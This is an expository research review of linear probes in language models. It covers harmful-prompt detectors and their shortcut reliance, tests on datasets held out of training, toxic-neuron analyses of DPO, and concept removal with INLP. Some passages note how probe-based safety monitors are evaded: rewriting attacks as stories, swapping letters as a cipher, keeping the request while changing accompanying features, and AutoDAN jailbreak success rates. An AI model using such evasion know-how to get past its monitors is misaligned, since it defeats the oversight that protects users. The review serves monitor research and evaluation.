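In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious prompts from the last token's activation in the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were support-vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and their accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets was above 98%. But a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98%.

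They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless, so the probes had evidently relied on phrasing. Specific words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest as malicious.

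The probes Wang and colleagues trained may have relied on superficial patterns because those patterns were enough to classify the training examples. This explanation fits the evidence better than their broader conclusion that such reliance is inherent to probing. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset, so the models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

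In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used training data in which vocabulary is a weaker clue to whether a question is unsafe. The dataset, XSTest, contains innocent questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained logistic regression probes on four base models and tested them on types of question held out of training. The probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier given only the text, so the probes must have used something beyond surface wording.

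The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 on these prompts, and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. They flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions from Alpaca, so a test that used only everyday instructions as harmless examples would have missed the high false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

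### Testing on datasets the probe has not seen

Researchers usually test a probe on texts set aside at random. If the harmful and harmless texts come from different datasets, a probe can score well on this test by recognising the dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes). Fomin fitted logistic regression probes on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

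| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The right-hand column pools scores from probes fitted on different data, which may not share a scale, so pooling could explain part of the fall. But accuracy also fell within individual datasets. On six datasets with official test sets, the Llama probe's accuracy was between 1 and 25 points lower when the dataset was left out of training. The results were also erratic across models. Probes trained without InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, detected 98.9% of the injections in Llama and none in the smallest Qwen.

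Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset was enough to determine the label. A linear classifier could identify the source dataset from Llama's last-layer activations 89% of the time. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that carry information about harm. Fomin also tested seven standard remedies, and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

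Wang and colleagues found a much steeper drop. Their Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on Alpaca and a set of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval, was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from those sources but detected only 29% of HarmBench and 42% of AdvBench. One Gemma probe detected nothing in HarmBench. These detection rates depend on a fixed threshold, and a probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones when both score below that threshold. Llorente-Saguer's probes kept AUROCs of at least 0.97 on prompts from many new sources, which suggests that some of the drop comes from misplaced thresholds. Tsatsos observed this effect directly when a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

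Holding out whole datasets is becoming part of normal practice. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how ordinary typos break probes, uses both Fomin's test and a random split. Its probe has an AUROC of 0.998 on the random split. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) try to reduce the shortcuts a probe can learn. They computed vectors for harmful and harmless personas, found the main axes along which these vectors vary, and gave the probe only the activation's position on those axes. These probes generalised better across ten evaluation datasets than probes fitted to the full activations.

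### A probe for each kind of harm

"Harmful" covers very different things, and a single probe might miss some of them. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted 55 linear probes at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each category of harm in a set of harmful questions, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They fitted each probe to the activations at every token of ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca.

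On held-out data, the probes on the residual stream had an average accuracy of 0.89. To test them on new sources, Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one detector, which labelled a prompt harmful if any probe did. On 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, average accuracy fell to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. The detector labelled most of the mathematics problems harmless but missed many of the harmful prompts, even though combining probes this way should make false alarms more likely than misses. Probes on the attention blocks' outputs did slightly better, with 0.90 on held-out data and 0.65 on the new sources.

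The 0.89 figure deserves little weight in any case. A tenth of 20 prompts is only two, and if the data was split by token instead, tokens from the same prompt could fall on both sides of the split.

Shah and colleagues also examined which words in 300 texts from RealToxicityPrompts scored highest on the probes. "Terrorism" was among the top ten for the weapons probe, but "the" scored 0.94 on the same probe, and the highest-scoring words for the employment-scam probe included "say", "top" and "stopped".

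At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the 55 probe vectors. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that harmfulness occupies a very small subspace. But all the probes used Alpaca prompts as their harmless class, so the shared direction could equally be what separates these harmful questions from the Alpaca prompts. When the researchers grouped the 55 vectors by similarity, the groups were unrelated to the broader categories of harm, which is hard to explain if the vectors capture what each kind of harm is about.

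Accuracy also did not predict the direction's effect on behaviour. The probes were accurate in both Llama and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but steering along the shared direction cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50% in Llama and left it at 100% in Qwen.

### One label for a whole conversation

Some shortcuts come from the training objective. A streaming probe scores a conversation token by token so that it can flag harm before the model finishes its answer. Its training labels usually cover the whole exchange and do not mark which tokens make it harmful. Training therefore has to combine the token scores into one, and common methods give most of the weight to the highest. A probe can then reduce its error by giving a high score to one technical term that appears in most harmful exchanges.

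*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where legitimate experts use the same terms as attackers. Existing probes raised false alarms on these terms even when their training data included plenty of harmless scientific discussion. He, Sel and colleagues averaged the token scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens and trained their probe on the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless exchanges, they added a penalty on variation among the high-scoring windows to discourage isolated spikes.

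At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines, one of which already had an AUROC of 0.974. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is less clear. The windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise the scores of all eight. In tests on chemical weapons with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over eight windows raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates from 78.9% to 81.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7%, but results varied between runs by more than two points. He and colleagues acknowledge that the probe still does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

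One of their experiments shows that a probe can respond to more than the literal text. They enciphered harmful requests, for example by swapping adjacent letters. A probe trained on ordinary text was close to chance on these, with an AUROC of about 0.60. After fine-tuning taught the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached up to 0.9885 without retraining, almost as high as on plain text. The probe must have responded to something the model had decoded, though that could have been just keywords.

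### Probes used only as detectors

A probe for catching harmful requests arguably doesn't need to find the model's own concept of harm. Its direction can merely correlate with harmfulness, provided the correlation holds on the requests the probe will be used on and false alarms stay rare.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed this reasoning in their work on Gemini. They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and they tested every probe on kinds of data that differed from its training data. The table shows their results for two linear probes, the more elaborate probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

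| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The mean probe missed nearly all the long attacks because averaging over so many tokens diluted the signal. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length a 100-token request contributes about one part in 9,000 to the average. Using the highest moving average fixed this but flagged one in seven long harmless prompts. The selected probe takes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest, which largely avoids both problems. Kramár and colleagues also combined this probe with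 Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the probe's result for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars.

Fomin's comparison with existing safety classifiers also gives some support to imperfect probes. With each dataset left out of training in turn, the Llama probe detected 59.5% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, while LlamaGuard detected 28.9% with a rate of 3.0%. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, which it was trained to detect, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7%.

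A detector need not track anything the model uses, but the more it relies on shortcuts, the easier it is to evade. Attackers can keep the harmful request and change the features that usually accompany it, much as abusive commenters misspell slurs to get past a word filter. The selected probe missed more than two-fifths of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories (last column of the table).

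## Using a toxicity probe to find toxic weights

In 2024, Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe to search for the weights that make GPT-2 medium write toxic text. They concluded that DPO leaves these weights in place and teaches the model to avoid triggering them. Yang and colleagues later found that these weights explain only a small part of DPO's effect.

### Ranking value vectors

Lee and colleagues fitted their probe to the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens. They trained it on 90% of the Jigsaw comments, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of the comments is toxic.

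A probe direction w can point to weights because the residual stream is a sum. The MLP neurons' part of the probe's score is

m₁(w · v₁) + m₂(w · v₂) + … 

with one term for each neuron in the model. The token embedding and the attention blocks supply the rest. A neuron whose value vector points along w therefore raises the score whenever its activation is positive. Lee and colleagues ranked all the value vectors by their cosine similarity with w and kept the top 128 as "toxic vectors". The ranking ignores how often and how strongly each neuron activates. It also ignores indirect effects, although a vector added in layer 12 can change the output of every later layer.

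The vocabulary readout suggests that the search worked, at least for the top-ranked vectors. The vector closest to the probe, from neuron 770 in layer 19, promotes swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash". One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", one in layer 16 promotes "coward" and "disgrace", and another in layer 19 promotes sexual terms. The probe's own readout is almost entirely obscenities, so the search found kinds of abuse that that readout does not show.

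Further down the list, the vectors' top tokens stop making sense. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether any of a vector's top ten tokens was toxic, and found only 59 vectors in GPT-2 medium with a toxic token. More than half of the 128 toxic vectors therefore have no recognisably toxic word in their top ten. The same test found 14 vectors with a toxic token in Mistral-7B, seven in Llama-3.1-8B and three in Gemma-2-2B, although those models have far more neurons.

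To summarise the 128 vectors, Lee and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The first direction promotes insults and swearwords. The second and third promote sexual terms, and those promoted by the third are mostly about women. Toxicity in GPT-2 medium therefore seems to involve several directions, which a single probe combines into one.

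Other researchers select neurons by when they activate instead of what they add to the stream. *SGM* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, takes each neuron's peak activation on every example and uses AUROC to measure how well these peaks separate toxic from harmless examples. If a neuron's AUROC, a, is above a threshold, the method multiplies its activation by 2(1 − a), so an AUROC of 0.9 cuts the activation to a fifth. This can select a neuron that responds to toxic input without promoting toxic output. Ranking by value vectors can instead select a neuron that would promote toxic words but hardly ever activates.

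### Subtracting the toxic directions

To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued the 1,199 challenge prompts. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, and scaled each vector so that the perplexity was close to the DPO-trained model's. A perplexity of 22 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely ones. The conference version of their paper adds Llama-2-7B.

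| Intervention | GPT-2 medium, toxicity | GPT-2 medium, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, toxicity | Llama-2-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.1 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.256 | 6.5 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.171 | 6.5 |
| Subtract the first singular direction | 0.268 | 23.5 | 0.246 | 6.5 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.138 | 6.6 |

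In GPT-2 medium, subtracting the probe direction reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did. In Llama-2-7B, subtracting a single value vector reduced toxicity much more than subtracting the probe direction used to find it, so the direction that best classifies comments was not the best one to subtract.

These results are of little help in explaining how the model produces toxicity, because the change is made at the last layer and no later layer processes it. Subtracting a multiple of w there shifts each token's logit by roughly the same amount in every context, with the largest reductions for the obscenities at the top of the probe's readout. The intervention therefore works much like a soft word filter. When Lee and colleagues subtracted neuron 770's value vector, which has a similar readout, GPT-2 medium continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an obscenity. It would take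 stronger evidence to show that the direction controls hostility than to show that it suppresses swearing.

### How DPO could leave toxic vectors in place

After DPO, every parameter in GPT-2 medium had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the toxic value vectors were practically unchanged. Their activations fell, however. Lee and colleagues explain this with the formula for a neuron's activation. If DPO shifts the residual stream at some layer from x to x + δ, and we leave out the normalisation, the activation becomes

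m = f(k · (x + δ)) = f(k · x + k · δ)

If k · δ is negative enough, the neuron stops activating on prompts that used to trigger it, even if its key vector k doesn't change. Lee and colleagues call δ an offset that lets the model bypass the toxic regions, which are the parts of activation space where k · x is positive for a toxic neuron.

The offset δ comes from changes to the value vectors of earlier layers, but surprisingly, most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to δ. They still produce the offset because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, turns negative inputs into small negative outputs instead of zero. If an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO changes its value vector by Δv, the neuron's output changes by −0.1Δv, which points away from Δv and so along δ. Thousands of these small changes add up to the offset.

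Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small because DPO penalises departures from the original model. The training settings may matter just as much. Lee and colleagues trained on about 6,700 pairs in batches of four, or about 1,700 steps, with a learning rate of one millionth. Their optimiser typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so even a weight that always moved in the same direction would change by only about 0.002. But Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and still found cosines of 0.99.

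The explanation also differs between models. In Llama-2-7B, Lee and colleagues did not find the earlier value vectors shifting to create an offset. A neuron's activation in that model is the product of a gate and a second linear function of the stream, and both became smaller for the toxic neurons. In both models, the toxic vectors remain while their activations fall, but that alone does not show that the fall makes the models less toxic.

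### How much the toxic neurons explain

Activation patching can test whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons. It copies selected activations from one model into another and measures the effect on the output. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) set the 128 toxic neurons in the original GPT-2 medium to their average activations after DPO. This lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.404, while DPO lowered it to 0.208, so the change in these neurons accounted for only 20% of DPO's reduction.

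The 2025 version, co-authored by Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, extends the test to 256 toxic neurons in each of four models. These neurons accounted for 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The Mistral figure is slightly uncertain because the main results give that model's toxicity after DPO as 0.191, while an appendix gives 0.221, which would raise the share to 18%. The Llama and Gemma figures correspond to drops in toxicity of 0.008 and 0.006, which could easily be noise.

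The 2024 results use Perspective's scores and the 2025 results use Detoxify's, but both lead to much the same conclusion for GPT-2 medium, with figures of 20% for 128 neurons and 24% for 256.

Those 256 neurons are only 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium but account for a quarter of DPO's effect, so the probe did locate unusually influential weights in that model. Most of the effect, however, came from neurons whose rank and readout would not have marked them as toxic.

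*Beyond Toxic Neurons* also reports a much lower figure for GPT-2 medium, 4.9%. This is the share of the total reduction in neurons' contributions along the probe direction that comes from toxic neurons whose positive activations fell. It includes only each neuron's direct contribution, whereas patching captures how later layers respond. The 4.9% calculation also uses a probe fitted to the last layer for every layer, which favours late layers.

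### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured every neuron's contribution along the probe direction before and after DPO. With u as the probe direction scaled to length 1, neuron i's contribution fell by

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · u

In each model, 52% to 58% of the neurons contributed less after DPO, and the rest contributed more. Since the value vectors barely change, nearly all of Δᵢ comes from changes in the activations. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with reduced contributions into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards the probe direction (T, toxic-aligned) or away from it (A, anti-toxic-aligned) and whether the activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N).

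| Group | v · u | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Share of group neurons, GPT-2 medium | Share of group neurons, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Positive | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| TN | Positive | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| AP | Negative | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| AN | Negative | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

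A negative activation reverses the effect of a neuron's value vector. Suppose the value vector has v · u = 2, so the ranking counts it as toxic, but the neuron's activation is −0.10. The neuron then adds 2 × (−0.10) = −0.20 along the probe direction, which makes the text less toxic. If DPO lowers the activation to −0.13, the contribution becomes −0.26 and the neuron counteracts toxicity more strongly. Deleting the neuron would set its contribution to zero and raise toxicity. For a value vector with v · u = −2, an activation of −0.10 adds 0.20 towards toxicity.

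Only 36 of GPT-2 medium's 128 toxic neurons had positive average activations. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* found that deleting just those 36 reduced toxicity slightly more than deleting all 128 (to 0.398 instead of 0.409). A negative activation reverses a value vector's effect, and *Projecting Out the Malice* found this reversal in vocabulary readouts, where toxic vectors with negative activations promote harmless tokens and supposedly non-toxic vectors with negative activations promote toxic ones. A label based only on the value vector is therefore incomplete, because it ignores the activation's sign.

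About 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have negative average activations, compared with about 50% in the three newer models. Yang and colleagues attribute negative activations to functions such as GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. The newer models multiply the function's output by a second factor that can be positive or negative, so the resulting activation can be strongly negative. That is probably why about half of their neurons have negative averages.

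The four groups arise partly by definition. With the value vectors fixed, a contribution can fall only if a toxic-aligned neuron's activation falls or an anti-toxic-aligned neuron's activation rises, so seeing each group's activations move in the expected direction is not evidence that DPO targets neurons according to their alignment. Yang and colleagues tested for such targeting and found correlations of only 0.001 to 0.004 between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with the probe. They describe the changes as largely random.

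They also tried replacing the single probe direction with the first three singular directions of GPT-2 medium's toxic vectors, and found that 74.7% of all value vectors pointed towards at least one of the three and away from another. They took this as a reason to keep the single probe, since a neuron could no longer be called simply toxic-aligned. But if each alignment were independently as likely to be positive as negative, all three signs would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, and 75% of vectors would have mixed signs. This result also suggests that, for most neurons, alignment with a toxicity direction is a chance effect of high-dimensional space and doesn't indicate what the neuron does.

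### Patching and editing many neurons

Even if most alignments are accidental, the small contributions could add up to a real effect on the output. Yang and colleagues tested this by patching whole groups of neurons in the original models to their average activations after DPO. The table gives the resulting Detoxify scores.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
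|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Neurons whose contribution rose | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |
| None, after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

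Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and nearly as much in the other two models. It can outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons whose changes push towards toxicity. Patching only those neurons made every model more toxic. This contrast is the best evidence that the probe direction is related to toxic output, since the sign of a neuron's change along that direction predicted which half of the neurons would lower toxicity and which would raise it.

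Patching all four groups reduced the quality of the models' text. Yang and colleagues compared each model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the real ones, using an F1 score that combines precision and recall over shared tokens. Patching lowered F1 from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama-3.1-8B, while DPO left it almost unchanged.

The activation editing method is meant to reproduce DPO's effect without a DPO-trained model. It selects the fraction β of neurons in each group that are most aligned with the probe and changes each of their activations by a small proportion α. Positive activations of toxic-aligned neurons and negative activations of anti-toxic-aligned neurons move towards zero, while activations in the other two groups move away from zero. Every edit therefore reduces the neuron's contribution along the probe direction.

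Changing just over half of the neurons by 1% (α = 0.01, β = 0.55) reduced toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral. These scores match or beat DPO in every model. Subtracting the probe direction at the last layer left toxicity higher, between 0.260 and 0.350. Editing the neurons hardly affected perplexity but lowered F1 more than DPO did, for example to 0.196 in Llama.

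A simple calculation suggests how a 1% change could be enough. Suppose each of Llama's 458,752 neurons contributes either +c or −c along the probe direction, with random signs. Most of the contributions cancel, so the total is typically about √458,752 × c, or 677c. Lowering 55% of the contributions by 0.01c each lowers the total by about 2,500c, because these changes all have the same sign. Real contributions vary in size and aren't independent, but many small changes in the same direction can still add up to more than much larger contributions that mostly cancel.

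That explanation is incomplete. By the same calculation, changing half of the neurons by 5% should have had a much larger effect than changing 55% of them by 1%, yet it reduced toxicity less in all four models. Yang and colleagues also tried editing the neurons with the smallest activations, for which a 1% change is tiny. In GPT-2 medium this lowered toxicity to 0.111, compared with 0.203 from editing the neurons most aligned with the probe, although it worked less well in the other models. The size of the change along the probe direction evidently does not determine how toxic the output will be.

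It is also unclear whether the changes are widely spread because of toxicity itself or because of DPO. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats toxicity as distributed across layers, and trains on several layers at once after an adaptation of an existing unlearning method gave poor results. But *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that reduces toxicity through changes concentrated in the deeper layers and at the toxic tokens, while DPO's changes are weaker and spread over more tokens and layers.

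### Replacing the probe with ten words

Yang and colleagues also tried activation editing without a probe. They averaged the token embeddings of five swearwords and mild curses, subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the difference as the toxicity direction.

| Direction used for editing (α = 0.01) | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
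|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, β = 0.55 | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
| Ten words, β = 0.55 | 0.282 | 0.318 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Ten words, β = 0.60 | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.216 | 0.162 |

At the same setting, the ten words did worse than the probe, but editing slightly more neurons made up most of the difference. With more aggressive editing (β = 0.8), toxicity in Llama fell to 0.116, but perplexity rose from about 7 to more than 300.

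Yang and colleagues present this as an alternative that needs few resources, for cases where labelled data are scarce. It also suggests that, at least for editing, much of what the probe learned from half a million comments is the difference between swearing and polite words. The evaluation cannot rule this out, because the challenge prompts tend to elicit swearing and toxicity classifiers rely heavily on it. To show that the probe had located more than swearing, researchers would need to edit along its direction and measure how much hostile text without swearwords the model produces.

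### The probe's role in the training data

Lee and colleagues used the same GPT-2 probe to find toxic vectors and to help produce the data for DPO. The data consisted of pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, with sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 medium generated the harmless continuation by choosing its most likely token at each step. They generated the toxic one with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which shifts a language model's activations during generation to raise the score of an attached classifier, in this case the toxicity probe. This gave 24,576 pairs, and Yang and colleagues used pairs from the same source for all four of their models.

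DPO therefore trained GPT-2 medium to avoid text that the model had produced while being pushed towards a higher probe score. Such training would probably reduce activity along the probe direction even if that direction captures only part of toxicity. If the rejected examples had been toxic comments written by people, DPO might have changed the model along other directions. The problem is less severe for Llama, Gemma and Mistral because Yang and colleagues analysed each with a probe fitted to its own activations, but all the probes were trained on the same Jigsaw comments.

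The drop in toxicity scores is not circular in this way, because the test prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and separate classifiers scored the output. It is still uncertain whether DPO would change the same neurons if the pairs had been made without a probe.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared DPO using a text classifier to judge which continuations were toxic with DPO using a probe. The text classifier reduced the toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.11, and a single probe reduced it to between 0.14 and 0.15. Newly trained probes then detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.770 in the model trained with the text classifier and 0.926 in the model trained with the probe. The choice of judge thus affected how much linearly readable information about toxicity remained. Lee and colleagues used a probe to generate toxic text, not to judge it, so the result does not carry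 over directly. But their finding that DPO leaves so much of the model's mechanism for producing toxic text intact may depend partly on how they made their training pairs.

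## Removing a concept with a probe

Some researchers delete a concept from a model's activations to stop the model from using it, for example to keep it from using gender when it classifies biographies. Others do it to find out whether the model was using the concept, by seeing what the model does worse afterward. Both purposes require removing the whole concept and nothing else, and deleting a probe's direction often doesn't do that.

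### From one projection to many

Projection removal, h′ = h − (w · h)w for a unit weight vector w, gives every text the same score on the original probe, but a newly trained probe can often still detect the concept. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best detector, along (1, −0.8), had an AUROC of 0.88. Projecting out that direction leaves all the activations on a line along (0.8, 1), and a text's position on that line still detects the concept with an AUROC of 0.63. The class averages originally differed in a different direction from the best detector's, so they still differ by (0.39, 0.49) after the projection.

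In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel and colleagues proposed repeating this step. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects out that probe's direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension, so a second round would leave none in the two-dimensional example.

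### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what information a model uses. If BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, relies on parts of speech to predict words, then deleting part-of-speech information should make its predictions worse. Any large deletion might make them worse, so they added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions. The other supplies the true part-of-speech labels as extra inputs and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of part-of-speech information is enough to explain the drop.

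The table shows their results for deletions from BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
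| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, yet deleting this information did no harm, so BERT was not using it at that point, though it may have used it in earlier layers. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret because INLP deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from deletion, but with only six properties they could have detected only a very strong one.

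They warn that their probes may have picked up features that only correlate with a property, in which case INLP removes those features too.

### Why a probe picks up other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use other features even when the concept is easy to read. They make three assumptions about a model with a main task. First, the activation splits cleanly into concept features and task features. Second, the concept features alone separate the two classes perfectly. Third, for the texts closest to the boundary of a clean probe, which uses only the concept features, the task features also point towards the correct class. The third assumption concerns only a few texts, and it is more likely to hold when the concept and the task label are correlated.

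The proof is about the maximum-margin probe, the limit of logistic regression without a penalty. Let γ be the distance from the clean probe's boundary to the closest texts. Now tilt the probe by a small angle θ towards the task features. The distance of one of those closest texts becomes

γ cos θ + s sin θ

where s is how far its task features lie on the correct side. The first term falls by only about γθ²/2, while the second adds about sθ, so for a small enough tilt all the closest texts end up further from the boundary. The other texts had distance to spare. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, even though the clean one was already 100% accurate.

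In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures how toxic a comment is and the second how political. The toxic comment closest to the boundary is at (1, 0.75) and the closest harmless one is at (−1, −0.75). The probe (1, 0), which measures only toxicity, has a margin of 1. The probe (0.8, 0.6), which also measures political content, has a margin of 1.25, the largest possible, so training favours it.

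Now project out (0.8, 0.6) from two new comments that are equally political, one toxic and one harmless.

| Comment | Before | Probe score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | (1, 0.2) | 0.92 | (0.264, −0.352) |
| Harmless | (−1, 0.2) | −0.68 | (−0.456, 0.608) |

Before the projection, the political coordinate was 0.2 for both comments, so it didn't indicate which was toxic. Afterwards it is negative for the toxic comment and positive for the harmless one. A topic classifier that uses only the sign of this coordinate labeled both comments political before the projection. It now labels the toxic one non-political, so its output depends on toxicity, the concept the projection was meant to remove.

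Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes the features in this way whenever the probe gives weight to both concept and task features. Later projections can't undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. If the probe gives weight only to task features, projection damages those features and leaves the concept intact. They also prove that repeated projection can shrink every activation to zero. This is less of a concern in practice, because any 768 independent projections would reduce a 768-dimensional space to zero, and researchers normally stop long before then. When the team applied INLP to real text, the activations got shorter but did not reach zero.

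### Deleting a concept that a classifier does not use

To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the task label. Removing it should therefore leave the classifiers' accuracy unchanged. For the three real datasets, they used activations from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They varied the correlation between the task and concept labels in the data used to fit the INLP probes, and measured it by κ, the share of texts on which the two labels agree. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation.

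| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove | Task accuracy after INLP, κ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Contains number words | Sentence length | 50% |
| MultiNLI | One sentence contradicts another | Negation words | 50% |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60% |
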